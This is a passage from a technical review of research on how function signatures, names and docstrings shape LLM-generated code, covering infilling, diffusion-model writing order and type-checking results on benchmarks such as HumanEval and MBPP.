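| ChatGPT (January 2023) | 65.2% | 22.0% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.3% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer (January 2023) | 31.1% | 14.6% | 27.4% |

Without the docstring, every tool lost more than half of its correct solutions. This is to be expected, because a HumanEval docstring explains the task and usually gives sample calls with their results. For example, `compare_one(a, b)` must return the larger of two values, accept numbers written as text with a decimal comma, and return `None` if the values are equal. The name and two parameters aren't enough to infer all of that. ChatGPT still solved a surprising 22.0% of the problems. Some HumanEval names describe the task, and the tools may also have seen solutions, since the benchmark had been public since 2021.

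With the function renamed, each tool solved only six or seven fewer of the 164 problems, and some of that drop could be chance. A model can mostly do without a meaningful name when the docstring explains the task. These tools are almost four years old, but the pattern makes sense for newer models too, since a docstring usually contains all the information in the name and more.

### Names that mislead

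A misleading function name can do more harm than a meaningless one like `foo`. In HumanEval, a function called `remove_duplicates` has to remove every element that occurs more than once. Given `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, it should return `[1, 3, 4]`, but most programmers would expect a function with that name to keep one of the 2s. The code from Google's Gemini kept one copy of each repeated element, as the name suggests. When researchers renamed the function `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, Gemini's new code passed all the tests.

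The researchers found this case while manually reviewing failed Python and Java solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini. They confirmed 292 links between failed problems and their causes, counting each cause separately when a problem had several. Misleading function signatures accounted for 20 of the 292 links, or about 7%, and 14 of those 20 came from Gemini on a multi-language version of HumanEval. Confusing wording in the request accounted for 143.

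The 7% figure is rough because the researchers confirmed a cause by changing the prompt and checking whether new code passed, and a model may pass on a second attempt by luck. In the `remove_duplicates` case, the new name both removes the misleading hint and repeats the requirement, so the repair doesn't show which change helped.

Even a spelling mistake in a name can affect the code a model writes. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, made small changes to the docstrings, function names, syntax and formatting of prompts in Java, C++ and JavaScript, without changing what the prompts asked for. All six models they tested did worse in all three languages, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

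In one of their examples, an older model called CodeGen-6B-Multi wrote a correct JavaScript function named `greatestCommonDivisor`. When the name was misspelled as `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model wrote a body that returns the second number, so for 25 and 15 it gives 15 instead of 5. The model made this mistake even though the comment above the function still described the task in plain words.

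This is a single example chosen to show that such failures happen, and the `foo` experiment suggests that they are not very common. But the `foo` figures are net changes. If renaming makes a model fail ten problems it used to solve and solve four it used to fail, the total drops by only six. Renaming may have changed more bodies than the totals suggest.

Rabbi and colleagues also tried having a language model repair altered docstrings before another model wrote the code. This helped only slightly with simple changes such as typing errors, and it sometimes made the results worse when the change affected the wording.

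### Adding a signature to the request

All these experiments start with a complete header and spoil part of it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, started with a plain description of the task and added things to it. They took 221 functions from real Python projects and wrote 32 prompts for each, covering every combination of five additions:

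- the signature of the original function;
- two examples of inputs and outputs;
- a list of the packages in use;
- an instruction to think step by step;
- an instruction to act as a careful software developer.

GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-22B answered all 7,072 prompts three times each. The signature had the clearest positive effect on correctness. Examples also helped GPT-4o and Llama3, while the other additions made no significant difference. GPT-4o did best with the signature and examples together, passing the tests 57.5% of the time. It did worst, at 47.1%, with only the instruction to think step by step. Khojah and colleagues were surprised that the gap was so small.

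Models that weren't given a signature had to write their own, and their errors show that they often misjudged the number or order of the arguments the tests would supply. For example, a model might write `find_user(user_id, users)` when the tests call `find_user(users, 7)`. The body would then try to loop over the number 7 and stop with an error, even though it agreed with its own header. A different function name did no harm, because Khojah and colleagues changed each name to the one the tests expected. So a signature helps partly because it shows the model how the tests will call its code, as the interfaces in SWE-Bench Pro do.

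When the prompt included a signature, functions that failed were more likely to finish running and return a wrong answer. The signature specified how to call the function but not what it should do in every case.

Supplying a signature also changed the body. Khojah and colleagues compared the models' code with the human-written originals after removing the signatures from both. Similarity was low throughout, with averages between 7.5% and 16.8% for Llama3, but it was higher when the prompt had included the signature. The human author's choice of name and parameters had steered the model towards that author's way of doing the task.

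With a signature, the functions that passed their tests were more complex and had more code smells, which are patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain. One possible reason is that the original signature includes parameters that the model would have left out, which the body then has to handle. The difference could also be a selection effect, because Khojah and colleagues measured quality only in functions that passed, and a signature may help a model pass on harder functions that need more complicated code.

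### Headers the model wrote itself

In nearly all of these experiments on the header's influence, a person or an existing project supplied the header. Khojah and colleagues also used prompts without a signature, which left the model to write the header, but they measured how those functions did in tests, not how each header affected its body.

Results for supplied headers should carry over to some extent to headers the model writes itself. If the text so far is identical, a left-to-right model assigns the same probabilities to the body whether a programmer typed `-> User` or the model generated it. In a chat, the text differs slightly when the header comes from the user, because markers show who wrote what. The experiments can't measure how often a model would write a harmful header itself. Models would probably seldom name a function `foo` or misspell "greatest".

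`remove_duplicates` is different, because a model could easily choose that name itself when asked to remove every element that occurs more than once. If the body then kept one copy of each element, the name might be the cause. But the model might also have misread the request from the start and based both the name and the body on that mistake. The finished function isn't enough to tell which happened.

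The pair-sorting example in the paper by Nainani and colleagues raises the same question about a function that works. Gemma itself wrote the docstring, which describes the result as "a new list of tuples". The body then uses `sorted(marks, ...)`, which creates a new list, whereas `marks.sort(...)` would have reordered the existing one. The docstring may have led the model to choose `sorted`, or the model may already have been going to use `sorted` and described it accurately in advance.

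An experiment could test whether the docstring affects the body by changing it to specify that the function returns the original list, reordered, and letting the model continue. If the model switched from `sorted` to `marks.sort(...)`, the docstring would be affecting the body. If it kept `sorted`, which creates a new list, its choice would not depend on that part of the docstring, and the function would contradict its documentation.

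## Experiments that change the order of writing

In the experiments described so far, the header was complete before the model started writing the body. Other researchers have relaxed this order, first by letting left-to-right models go back and insert code, and later by building models with no fixed order. By the chain rule, an exact model would gain nothing from a different order, so any gain must come from the errors of real models or from the extra computation that a different order often involves.

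### Left-to-right models that go back

Researchers can teach an ordinary left-to-right model to fill a gap by rearranging its training text. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, called infilling, which cuts a piece of code at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, puts the middle last, and adds markers between the pieces. The model still predicts one token after another, but it predicts the middle with the beginning and end already in its context.

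With infilling, a model can write a function's header after its body. A programmer who has finished the body of `find_user` can leave a gap after the arrow, and the model fills in the return type using the `return None` in the body. Zheng and colleagues mention type prediction and docstring generation among the uses of infilling. But plain infilling requires code on both sides of the gap, so it helps with annotating an existing function, not with writing a new one.

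Zheng and colleagues noticed that a model trained this way has also learned to write an ending straight after a beginning, with the middle still missing. Their method, self-infilling, uses this to write a whole function:

1. The model writes left to right until even its most probable next token has a probability below 0.25.
2. It skips ahead and writes an ending. For Python functions, the researchers supply the word `return` and the model completes the line.
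3. It goes back and fills in the middle.
4. It rewrites the ending from left to right, now with the middle in view. The opening of the new ending then starts another round from step 2.

They tested four models on HumanEval, with and without the rewriting in step 4. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Left to right | Ending first, no rewriting | One round | Two rounds |
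|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 34.1 | 29.9 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.4 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 31.7 | 27.4 | 33.5 | 36.0 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 35.4 | 29.2 | 37.8 | 38.4 |

Writing the ending first made every model worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of joining a new middle to an ending already written. The gain came from rewriting, and after two rounds it was 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points (1.4 to 2.8 on MBPP). Some of that gain may reflect more work, since the model writes large parts of the function several times, while the left-to-right version writes it once. The rewriting also never changes the prompt, which on HumanEval contains the function header.

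JumpCoder, the system that Chen and colleagues built to repair missing declarations, works line by line with two models:

1. The main model writes the next line. Meanwhile an infilling model proposes a new line in front of each of the few existing lines where the main model had been least sure how to begin.
2. A parser looks for names that the code uses but never defines. If a proposed line supplies the missing name, the system accepts it.
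3. Otherwise the main model scores the existing lines again with each proposed line in place. A proposal survives if the scores rise clearly for an unbroken run of lines after it, and if that run covers more than half of them.
4. The best surviving proposal goes into the code, and the system deletes any lines beyond the improved run so that the main model can write them again. If no proposal survives, the next line goes at the end as usual.

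On HumanEval, the basic version of JumpCoder raised the scores of six models by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. A 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model gained the most, rising from 40.9% to 44.5%. The strongest model, WizardCoder 34B, rose from 73.8% to 74.4% by solving one more problem out of 164. On MBPP, the gains ranged from 0 to 2.4 points. Some insertions broke correct code, but even always keeping the better of the old and new versions would have raised HumanEval scores by no more than 4.8 points.

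JumpCoder can insert a missing import above `find_user` or a missing variable before the loop. It never edits existing lines, so it would leave `-> User` unchanged. Both systems date from 2024, and a coding agent that reopens its files can now do far more. They remain useful because they separate the effect of writing order from the effect of revisiting earlier code, which agents combine. Revisiting earlier code helped, but changing the order alone did not.

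### Drafting the function while reasoning

A reasoning model can write a complete function, including its header, before it begins its answer. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*. They gave 230 Python tasks from real projects to five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and two annotators labelled the actions in each of the 1,150 reasoning texts. They identified 15 kinds of action in four phases: gathering requirements, planning, writing code and reflecting on it.

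Only about 10% of the reasoning texts skipped the code-writing phase. In the rest, the model drafted at least some code before starting its answer, so it could have seen the function body before settling on the header. Most of the models then considered unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a missing dictionary key. DeepSeek-R1-7B, the only one of the five from outside the Qwen3 and QwQ families, worked more or less straight through. It looked for ambiguities, unusual inputs and alternative solutions in only 15% to 46% of its texts, compared with more than 80% for the other models.

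Much of this reasoning was about parameters and return values. One model inferred that a function had to be a method of an object because its first parameter was `self`. Another, given a function that takes `commands` and `args`, alternated between reading `commands` as one command and as a list of commands to run in turn. For `find_user`, the same kind of reasoning would lead a model to consider the case where no user is found.

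However, every prompt already contained the signature and docstring. The model that reasoned about `commands` was interpreting an interface it had been given, and it had no reason to consider a better one. The study therefore shows that reasoning models examine headers closely, but not that they revise headers they wrote themselves.

It also offers little evidence that the reasoning improved the code. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B solved 30.9% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 30.0% with it off, and the smallest Qwen3 model did slightly worse with it on. When a model noticed an ambiguity while reasoning, its code was correct slightly less often than when it didn't. This is probably because a vague docstring makes a model more likely both to notice an ambiguity and to fail the task. Even a model that recognises an ambiguity in a fixed header can only guess what the project's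 author meant.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, asked how early in its output a model has what it needs to solve a problem. They ran two sizes of Qwen3 on HumanEval, each with thinking on and off. They cut each output at 10% steps from 10% to 90% of its length and let the model continue eight times from each cut. They counted the model as committed at the first cut from which at least six of the eight continuations passed the tests (seven with thinking off). Between 85% and 88% of the tokens came after commitment. The earliest possible commitment point was 10%, and the averages were between 12.4% and 14.7%, so more than half of the problems must have met the condition at the first cut.

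This would suggest that a reasoning model has plenty of room left to check a header against a body it has already worked out. But "commitment" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, because nothing is final at that point. The eight continuations could each use a different algorithm, as long as they pass.

An easy problem can also meet the condition regardless of what the first tenth of the output contains. If a model solves a problem on 80% of attempts from scratch, the chance that at least six out of eight attempts succeed is already about 80%. Wang and Zhu checked for this effect on mathematics problems and found that the first tenth of the reasoning contributed almost nothing, since Qwen3-32B scored 87.6% from scratch and 89.0% when continuing from it. The same may well be true of HumanEval, which is now an easy benchmark.

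They also found that stopping early and taking the majority answer from the continuations raised Qwen3-32B's score with thinking on from 64.6% to 78.2%. They conclude that long reasoning on code can spoil a plan that was right at first. But they compared one full attempt with a vote among eight, so the voting could account for part of the gain. With thinking off, the same model scored 82.9% in a single attempt, which is odd for a reasoning model and may be partly due to the test set-up.

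The finding is also limited for headers because HumanEval supplies the signature and docstring, so the interface was fixed before the model began reasoning. A model that has to design the interface itself might reach a workable solution much later, or reach eight workable solutions with eight different signatures.

### Models that fill in the page in any order

A diffusion language model can take a function's body into account before finalizing its header, without writing a draft first. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in DiffusionGemma, Google's open model. The model starts with a canvas of random tokens, 256 of them in the paper's tests. At each step it predicts every position at once, using the text on both sides. It keeps the tokens it predicts with high confidence, replaces the others with new random tokens, and repeats.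 The text usually stops changing after 12 to 16 steps.

Once a canvas is finished, it joins the prompt and the model starts a new one. The model can then no longer change the finished text, just as a left-to-right model can't change what it has already written. A short function like `find_user` fits on one canvas, so its return type can change until the last step. If a function runs over several canvases, its header becomes final when the first canvas is finished.

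Engels and colleagues recorded when each token settled. Their annotated example was a request for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous subarray of a list. The function's name and the code block markers settled first, followed by the core loop. The tracking variables and comments settled last, even though they appear above the loop. The researchers say the pattern recurs across many code prompts and that docstrings also tend to settle after the core logic. They give no counts, and they list how often such behaviours occur as an open question.

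If the pattern is common, it matters most for over-promises, because DiffusionGemma would settle the search loop before writing the sentence about `KeyError` and could describe what the loop does instead of predicting it. The example is weaker evidence about contradictions, since Engels and colleagues report when the name settled but not when the parameters or the return type did.

In another example from their study, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before its reasoning. At step 4, its best guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below the answer, worked out the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A return type could change in the same way after the model has written the function body below it.

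In some runs, however, the model settled on an early answer before it finished reasoning and never corrected it. Engels and colleagues often saw this where a correction would have shifted the rest of the text by one or more tokens. In `find_user`, changing `User` to `User | None` adds tokens near the top of the function and shifts everything below, while changing the final `return None` to a `raise` shifts only whatever follows the function. So when the signature and body don't match, it may still be easier for a diffusion model to change the body to fit the signature, although nobody has measured this.

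Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dream-Coder 7B*, report that their diffusion model uses three different orders:

- **Sketch first.** On programs that need a full structure, it writes function signatures, control flow and variable declarations early and fills in the details afterwards.
- **Left to right.** On single functions such as those in HumanEval and MBPP, it goes mostly from top to bottom, with small local corrections.
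- **Interleaved.** On questions about what a piece of code does, it may write key logical conditions first and the steps around them later.

The Dream-Coder paper illustrates each order of writing with one coloured example and gives no counts. It also says the benchmark results confirm the value of each pattern, which they can't do. On LiveCodeBench, Dream-Coder's instruction-tuned version scored 21.4% and Qwen2.5-Coder, the comparable left-to-right model, scored 19.3%. On HumanEval, Dream-Coder scored 82.9% and Qwen2.5-Coder scored 88.4%. The two models had different training, and a fair test would use the same model and change only its order of writing.

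The sketch-first example is still the most interesting one for headers. In it, Dream-Coder wrote a program about recolouring a row of cells, which reads its input as text and prints its results. It divided the work among helper functions such as `repaint(colors, start, new_color)` and `count_colors(colors, target_color)`. Apparently no test calls these by name, so the model could choose their interfaces freely and could do so late. According to Xie and colleagues, however, signatures are among the first things it writes in such programs.

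### Why the order drifts back to left to right

*From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) held the models fixed. It studied masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill in tokens step by step, so they need a rule for choosing which blank to fill next. The usual rules are confidence-based and pick the position where the model's prediction has the highest confidence. The paper compared three such rules with strict left-to-right order and random order.

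They turned each program into a tree of its parts, with functions containing loops, loops containing assignments and so on. To compare two programs, they counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, divided that number by the size of the larger tree, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical trees score 1. For each program, they found the most similar of 32 programs that the same model had written from left to right.

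On HumanEval, the correct programs that Dream-7B-Instruct wrote in confidence-based order scored between 0.94 and 0.96 for similarity to left-to-right code. Those written in random order scored 0.70, so correct solutions with a different structure exist, but the confidence-based rules seldom found them. LLaDA, another model, scored 0.97 when given a component trained to choose the order. The lowest scores came from Dream-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark where Xie and colleagues report sketching. Its correct programs scored 0.76, compared with about 0.62 for random order.

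Earlier researchers had blamed the training data, in which text runs from left to right. Kim and colleagues argue that there is a deeper cause, which they call positional uncertainty. A model can know that a token belongs in the program without knowing where. They add up the probability of a token v over all blank positions to get its total mass, m(v), and then find the largest share that any single position holds:

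LOC(v) = max over positions i of pᵢ(v) / m(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability of v at position i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts a `None` near the end of `find_user`. The length of the loop is still undetermined, so the model gives `None` a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions. The total mass is 0.9, but LOC is only one third. The model gives the colon at the end of the signature a probability of 0.95 at one position, so a confidence-based rule fills in the colon. In the models that Kim and colleagues examined, many tokens with a large total mass stayed blank because their mass was spread out, while the tokens that were revealed tended to have less mass but more concentrated positions.

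Similarly, when Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a function that checks brackets, the word "bracket" spread over a stretch of the docstring before settling into its final positions.

Positional uncertainty would also explain why models write signatures early even when nothing forces them to. The signature's position at the top is predictable, while the positions of the `return` statements, which decide whether the return type is right, stay uncertain longest. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Kim and colleagues did not track signatures, but it fits both the DiffusionGemma example and Dream-Coder's sketches.

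The similarity scores contradict those two reports less than they seem to. The scores compare finished programs, and a model can write the loop before the comments and still produce the program it would have written from top to bottom. The comparison also replaces function and variable names with placeholders and leaves out top-level docstrings, so the scores would not show it if a model wrote better docstrings by leaving them until last.

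Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. They first retrained Dream-Coder to insert new blanks between existing tokens. Tokens then no longer had fixed positions, so the model could make room for `| None` after `User`. The retrained model moved back and forth between unfinished parts of a program far more than Dream-Coder did. On HumanEval, it solved more problems when each model had 16 attempts, but fewer with four (78.7% against 81.3%). The two did about equally well on MBPP. More varied orders led to more varied programs, which helps someone who can test many of them and keep one.

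The second remedy was a small model, trained from scratch, that chooses which segment to write next, where a segment can be a whole line of code. Kim and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems, which it solves by writing short Python programs. It did more than 6% better when it chose the order itself than when it had to write its segments from left to right or in random order. This experiment isolates the effect of order better than the others here, but it doesn't show whether the model left any part of a header until later.

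### Holding back the answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, studied a case where letting a model choose the order in which it generates tokens does harm. The masked diffusion models they used cannot change a token once it is revealed. On mathematics problems, the answer appears after the reasoning in the text, but the models may generate it before the reasoning. When instructed to think step by step, LLaDA-8B generated the answer first on 24.5% of 1,069 school-level problems.

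Limiting the model to positions within 16 tokens of the first remaining blank forced it to work roughly from left to right, so the reasoning came before the answer. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.2%.

That restriction changes the timing of every token, so a second experiment delayed only one. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 problems into multiple-choice questions and laid out the canvas in advance, with 280 positions for reasoning and one for the letter of the answer. In one condition, they kept the answer position blank until step 140, about halfway through. In a control condition, they instead held back one reasoning token, chosen because the model would otherwise have fixed it at about the same time as the answer.

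| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token did. Dream-7B gained by far the most, but it also had the most room to improve.

Reserving a position for the answer seems to make the model fill it in early. Without intervention, Dream-7B fixed the answer letter within the first 1% of the process. On other mathematics problems, where it wrote freely with no position reserved for the answer, it did not fix the answer until about 42% of the way through. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ as well as the layout. But a return type is similar to the answer letter because it is short, it depends on work elsewhere in the text, and the language's syntax reserves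 a place for it.

The left-to-right restriction made no measurable difference to accuracy on code. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on HumanEval, or about two problems, and by 0.4 points on MBPP, both within the range of chance. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a function has no separate answer that a model could commit to too early, because the body and return value together make up the answer. They add that order may still matter for signatures or return expressions, and that testing this would require tracking those parts separately.

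In a mathematics problem, the left-to-right restriction puts the reasoning before the conclusion that depends on it, but in a function it puts the header before the body. A model that would have left the return type until last could no longer do so. The experiment on code therefore tests whether left-to-right order does harm, and it found none. To test whether a late header helps, the researchers would have to hold back the header, as they held back the answer letter.

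### What a fixed interface hides

Even that test would need problems other than HumanEval's, because HumanEval supplies the function header and a new order of writing can only rearrange the body. The gains from self-infilling and JumpCoder on HumanEval, and the lack of a gain in the study by Yeom and colleagues, are all results about writing function bodies.

In MBPP, the model writes the declared return type and the docstring, but the tests check neither. If a test expects `None` for a missing user, a version of `find_user` that returns `None` passes even if its declared return type is `User` or its docstring documents a `KeyError` that it never raises. A model could stop making both mistakes without changing its score.

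Programs that only read and print text, like the one about recolouring cells, come closer to a fair test. A badly chosen helper function can make the rest of the program harder to write, and some of that difficulty would show up in the results, mixed with every other reason programs fail.

A direct experiment could use the design of the multiple-choice test. Researchers would ask a diffusion model for functions without specifying their interfaces, and keep the return type and docstring blank until most of the body was in place. In a control condition, they would keep an equal number of tokens in the body blank for just as long. A type checker could then count contradictions between the return type and the body, and a reader could compare each docstring with the code. The blank for the return type would have to be several tokens wide, or the model would need to be able to insert tokens. Otherwise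 it might write `User` only because `User | None` did not fit.

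## Type checks of bodies against their declared types

A type checker can check a thousand functions for contradictions in seconds, which would take a person days. However, most published figures come from compilers, which report all type errors together, and only some of those errors are conflicts between a function's body and its own signature.

### How a checker reads `find_user`

The checker assumes the signature is correct and works through the body, keeping a table of the names in use and their types. At first the table contains `users`, a list of `User` records, and `user_id`, an integer. The line `for user in users` adds `user`, which must be a `User` because `users` contains only `User` records.

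The checker then infers the type of each returned value and compares it with the declared return type. `return user` passes because `user` is a `User`. `None` is not a `User`, so mypy reports an error for `return None` even if callers only search for ids that exist.

A Python function that reaches its end without a `return` gives back `None`, so mypy reports `Missing return statement` if the function is declared to return another type. For a small language modelled on TypeScript, *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) requires every returned expression to have the declared type and every path through the body to end in such a return. An `if` with an `else` meets the second requirement only if both branches return or the code after them does.

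One of their examples, written by DeepSeek Coder 33B, shows how strict the second rule is. The function `largest_divisor` should return a number. Its loop tries each number from n − 1 down to 1 and returns the first that divides n. If n is above 1, the function always returns a number, since 1 divides everything. If n is 1 or less, the loop never starts and the function returns `undefined`, JavaScript's value for something missing, so the compiler rejects the function.

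Four kinds of contradiction matter for headers. The first three examples in the table are changes to `find_user`, with mypy's messages. The fourth is in TypeScript, where a class can declare that it provides every member of a named interface.

| Contradiction | Example | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return type | `return None` under `-> User` | `Incompatible return value type` |
| A path that returns nothing | the last line deleted | `Missing return statement` |
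| A parameter used as another type | `user_id.strip()`, which trims text | `"int" has no attribute "strip"` |
| A missing interface member | a class `MemoryStore` without the `findUser` method that `UserStore` requires | `Class 'MemoryStore' incorrectly implements interface 'UserStore'` |

None of these messages shows whether the signature or the body is wrong. If the ids are actually strings, `user_id.strip()` is fine and the signature should have declared `str`.

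### How often generated code fails the check

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote functions from a description, the share of programs that failed to compile ranged from 2.4% to 16.2% across models on HumanEval, and from 4.9% to 20.8% on MBPP. Over all six models, about one program in 13 failed to compile on HumanEval and about one in nine on MBPP.

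The 94% also covers calls to functions that don't exist and wrong arguments to library functions, so it isn't a rate of contradictions between bodies and signatures. Of the three repaired programs that the paper prints, only `largest_divisor` contradicts its own signature. Another calls `split` without an argument, which Python allows and TypeScript doesn't. In the third, TypeScript infers an unhelpful type for an empty list. The benchmarks supplied every header, so even the real contradictions are with signatures the model didn't write.

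The breakdown is missing partly because TypeScript uses the same error code for a wrong return value and a wrong value in a local variable. In both cases, the code means that a value of one type is "not assignable" to another. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) counts errors by their official codes, so researchers would have to inspect each offending line to separate the two cases.

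Larger collections have the same gap. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) sorts 86,726 failing programs written by seven mostly older models, but has no category for a body that contradicts its signature. Incompatible types made up about 20% of compilation errors in C++, 22% in C and 43% in both Java and Rust, but that category combines wrong arguments with wrong operands.

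Some conflicts between a body and its header appear under other error labels. *PROBE* (2026), the benchmark behind that collection, prints a Java method with the signature `modInverse(long a, int m)`, where `m` is presumably the modulus. The body ends with `return x % MOD`, but `MOD` is defined only inside a different method. The compiler reports an undefined name, although the mistake may have been not using the parameter `m`.

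Type errors were also harder to repair. Given the error message and another attempt, the models turned 7.8% of programs with incompatible types into fully correct ones, compared with 12% to 15% for most other kinds of error. Nogueira and colleagues explain that fixing a type mismatch requires working out how a value is used elsewhere, while a missing import needs one local edit.

### Rates for 2026 models

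Newer models still produce many type errors when the task is hard enough. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task, translating C libraries into Rust and using library functions that had recently changed. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one compiler error, before and after the model revised its code in response to the compiler's messages.

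| Model | Translation, no feedback | Translation, with feedback | Changed libraries, no feedback | Changed libraries, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 7.5% | 51.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 46.1% | 3.9% | 65.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 16.7% |

These rates are high by design, because the researchers started the translation set with 100 libraries and dropped about 80 that GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.8 could already translate without feedback. Type mismatches were the most common error the researchers' system caught while the models were writing, at 38.2% on translation and 37.4% on changed libraries. Rust's error code for a mismatch covers arguments and assignments as well as return values. Both tasks supplied the function signatures.

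*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on an easier set of tasks, 301 programs for industrial controllers, with each program's inputs and outputs declared in advance. GPT-5.5's programs compiled at the first attempt 96.7% of the time. Among 1,505 first attempts by five of the models, 146 failed to compile, and in 21 of those (1.4% of all the attempts) the first compiler message was about incompatible types. The models changed the declared interface in 0.25% of a larger set of outputs. Models seem to have little trouble keeping to an interface they are given.

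Coding agents can run a compiler themselves, but build errors still account for many of their failures on long tasks. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade a project from one version to the next, build errors made up 26% of GPT-5.4's failures and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These figures combine syntax errors, type mismatches and unresolved names.

Tests in Python reveal even less about contradictions, because Python ignores declared types when it runs. It raises a `TypeError` when an operation receives a value of a type it can't handle, such as when code adds a number to text. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, collected 12,837 errors by 14 models on HumanEval, and only 1.7% were a `TypeError`. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), which used newer models including GPT-5, the share was 11.7% of 797 failures.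 These counts would not include the contradiction in the faulty `find_user`, which returns `None` without raising an error.

A checker's settings change the count too. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) had models translate JavaScript into TypeScript, then checked the same translations again with TypeScript's strict option on. The acceptance rate for the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 33.3% to 20.7%. Among other things, the strict option stops `null` from counting as a value of every type. Without it, the compiler would accept a TypeScript version of `find_user` that declares `User` as its return type but returns `null`.

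### Blocking tokens that cannot fit

All these checks come after the model has finished. Type-constrained decoding, the method that Mündler and colleagues propose, checks while the model writes. It removes any token that would make a well-typed program impossible:

1. The model proposes a next token.
2. A parser reads it character by character. The parser keeps track of the declared names, their types and the return type of the function it is in.
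3. If an expression is unfinished, the parser lists the types it could still have. When a program contains a number called `x` and a text called `xy`, the letter `x` could become either.
4. From each of those types, a search looks for a route to the type that the position requires. A route can go through operators, function calls and members of a value.
5. If there is no route, the system sets the token's probability to zero and the model draws another.

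In the paper's example, the function tests whether a text contains a whole number, and the model has written `parseInt(num`. The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` requires text. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The search finds that every number has a member `toString`, a function that returns text, so it allows `.toString()` and blocks the comma. With the constraint on, CodeLlama wrote `.toString()`.

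A `return` statement works the same way, with the declared return type as the goal. In a function declared to return a string, the model may write `return num`, because `.toString()` could still follow, but it may not end the statement there with a semicolon. The parser also blocks the function's closing brace until every path returns a value. In `largest_divisor`, this forced the model to add a line after the loop, and it wrote `return 1`.

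Mündler and colleagues call that line a correct fallback. It satisfies the compiler, but it runs only when n is 1 or less. In those cases the loop has no smaller divisor to find, so the function now returns an answer where none exists.

The method rarely rejects the first token a model proposes. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, that token was acceptable 99.4% of the time. Even so, the method reduced compilation errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.9%, respectively.

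The effect on correctness was much smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms when models wrote from a description, and by 5.0% when they translated from Python. Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. When models repaired programs that had failed to compile, the share rose by 37.0%, from a low base.

The paper's way of counting favours its method. The method's parser handles only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used the constrained version only for the failures. The constraints therefore could not reduce the number of programs that compiled. Each failed program also got a second attempt, and some would have compiled on that attempt without constraints. A fairer control would have regenerated the failed programs both with and without constraints.

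### When the constraint rejects good programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the comparison without that safeguard. They used the same six models and the same constraining software, and constrained every program from start to finish. The models also wrote programs without constraints, which the ordinary TypeScript compiler checked once they were finished. Each model attempted each HumanEval problem ten times at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of tokens is). The table gives the results at the lowest temperature, in percent.

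| Model | Passed tests, constrained | Passed tests, free | Compiled, constrained | Compiled, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0 | 35.7 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5 | 58.4 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 98.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0 | 74.8 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5 | 50.3 | 94.9 | 92.6 |

Every model passed more tests when it wrote without constraints. For CodeLlama, constraining the output produced more programs that compiled but fewer that were correct. For Qwen2.5, it reduced both numbers, partly because 3.5% of the constrained programs ran out of time or tokens.

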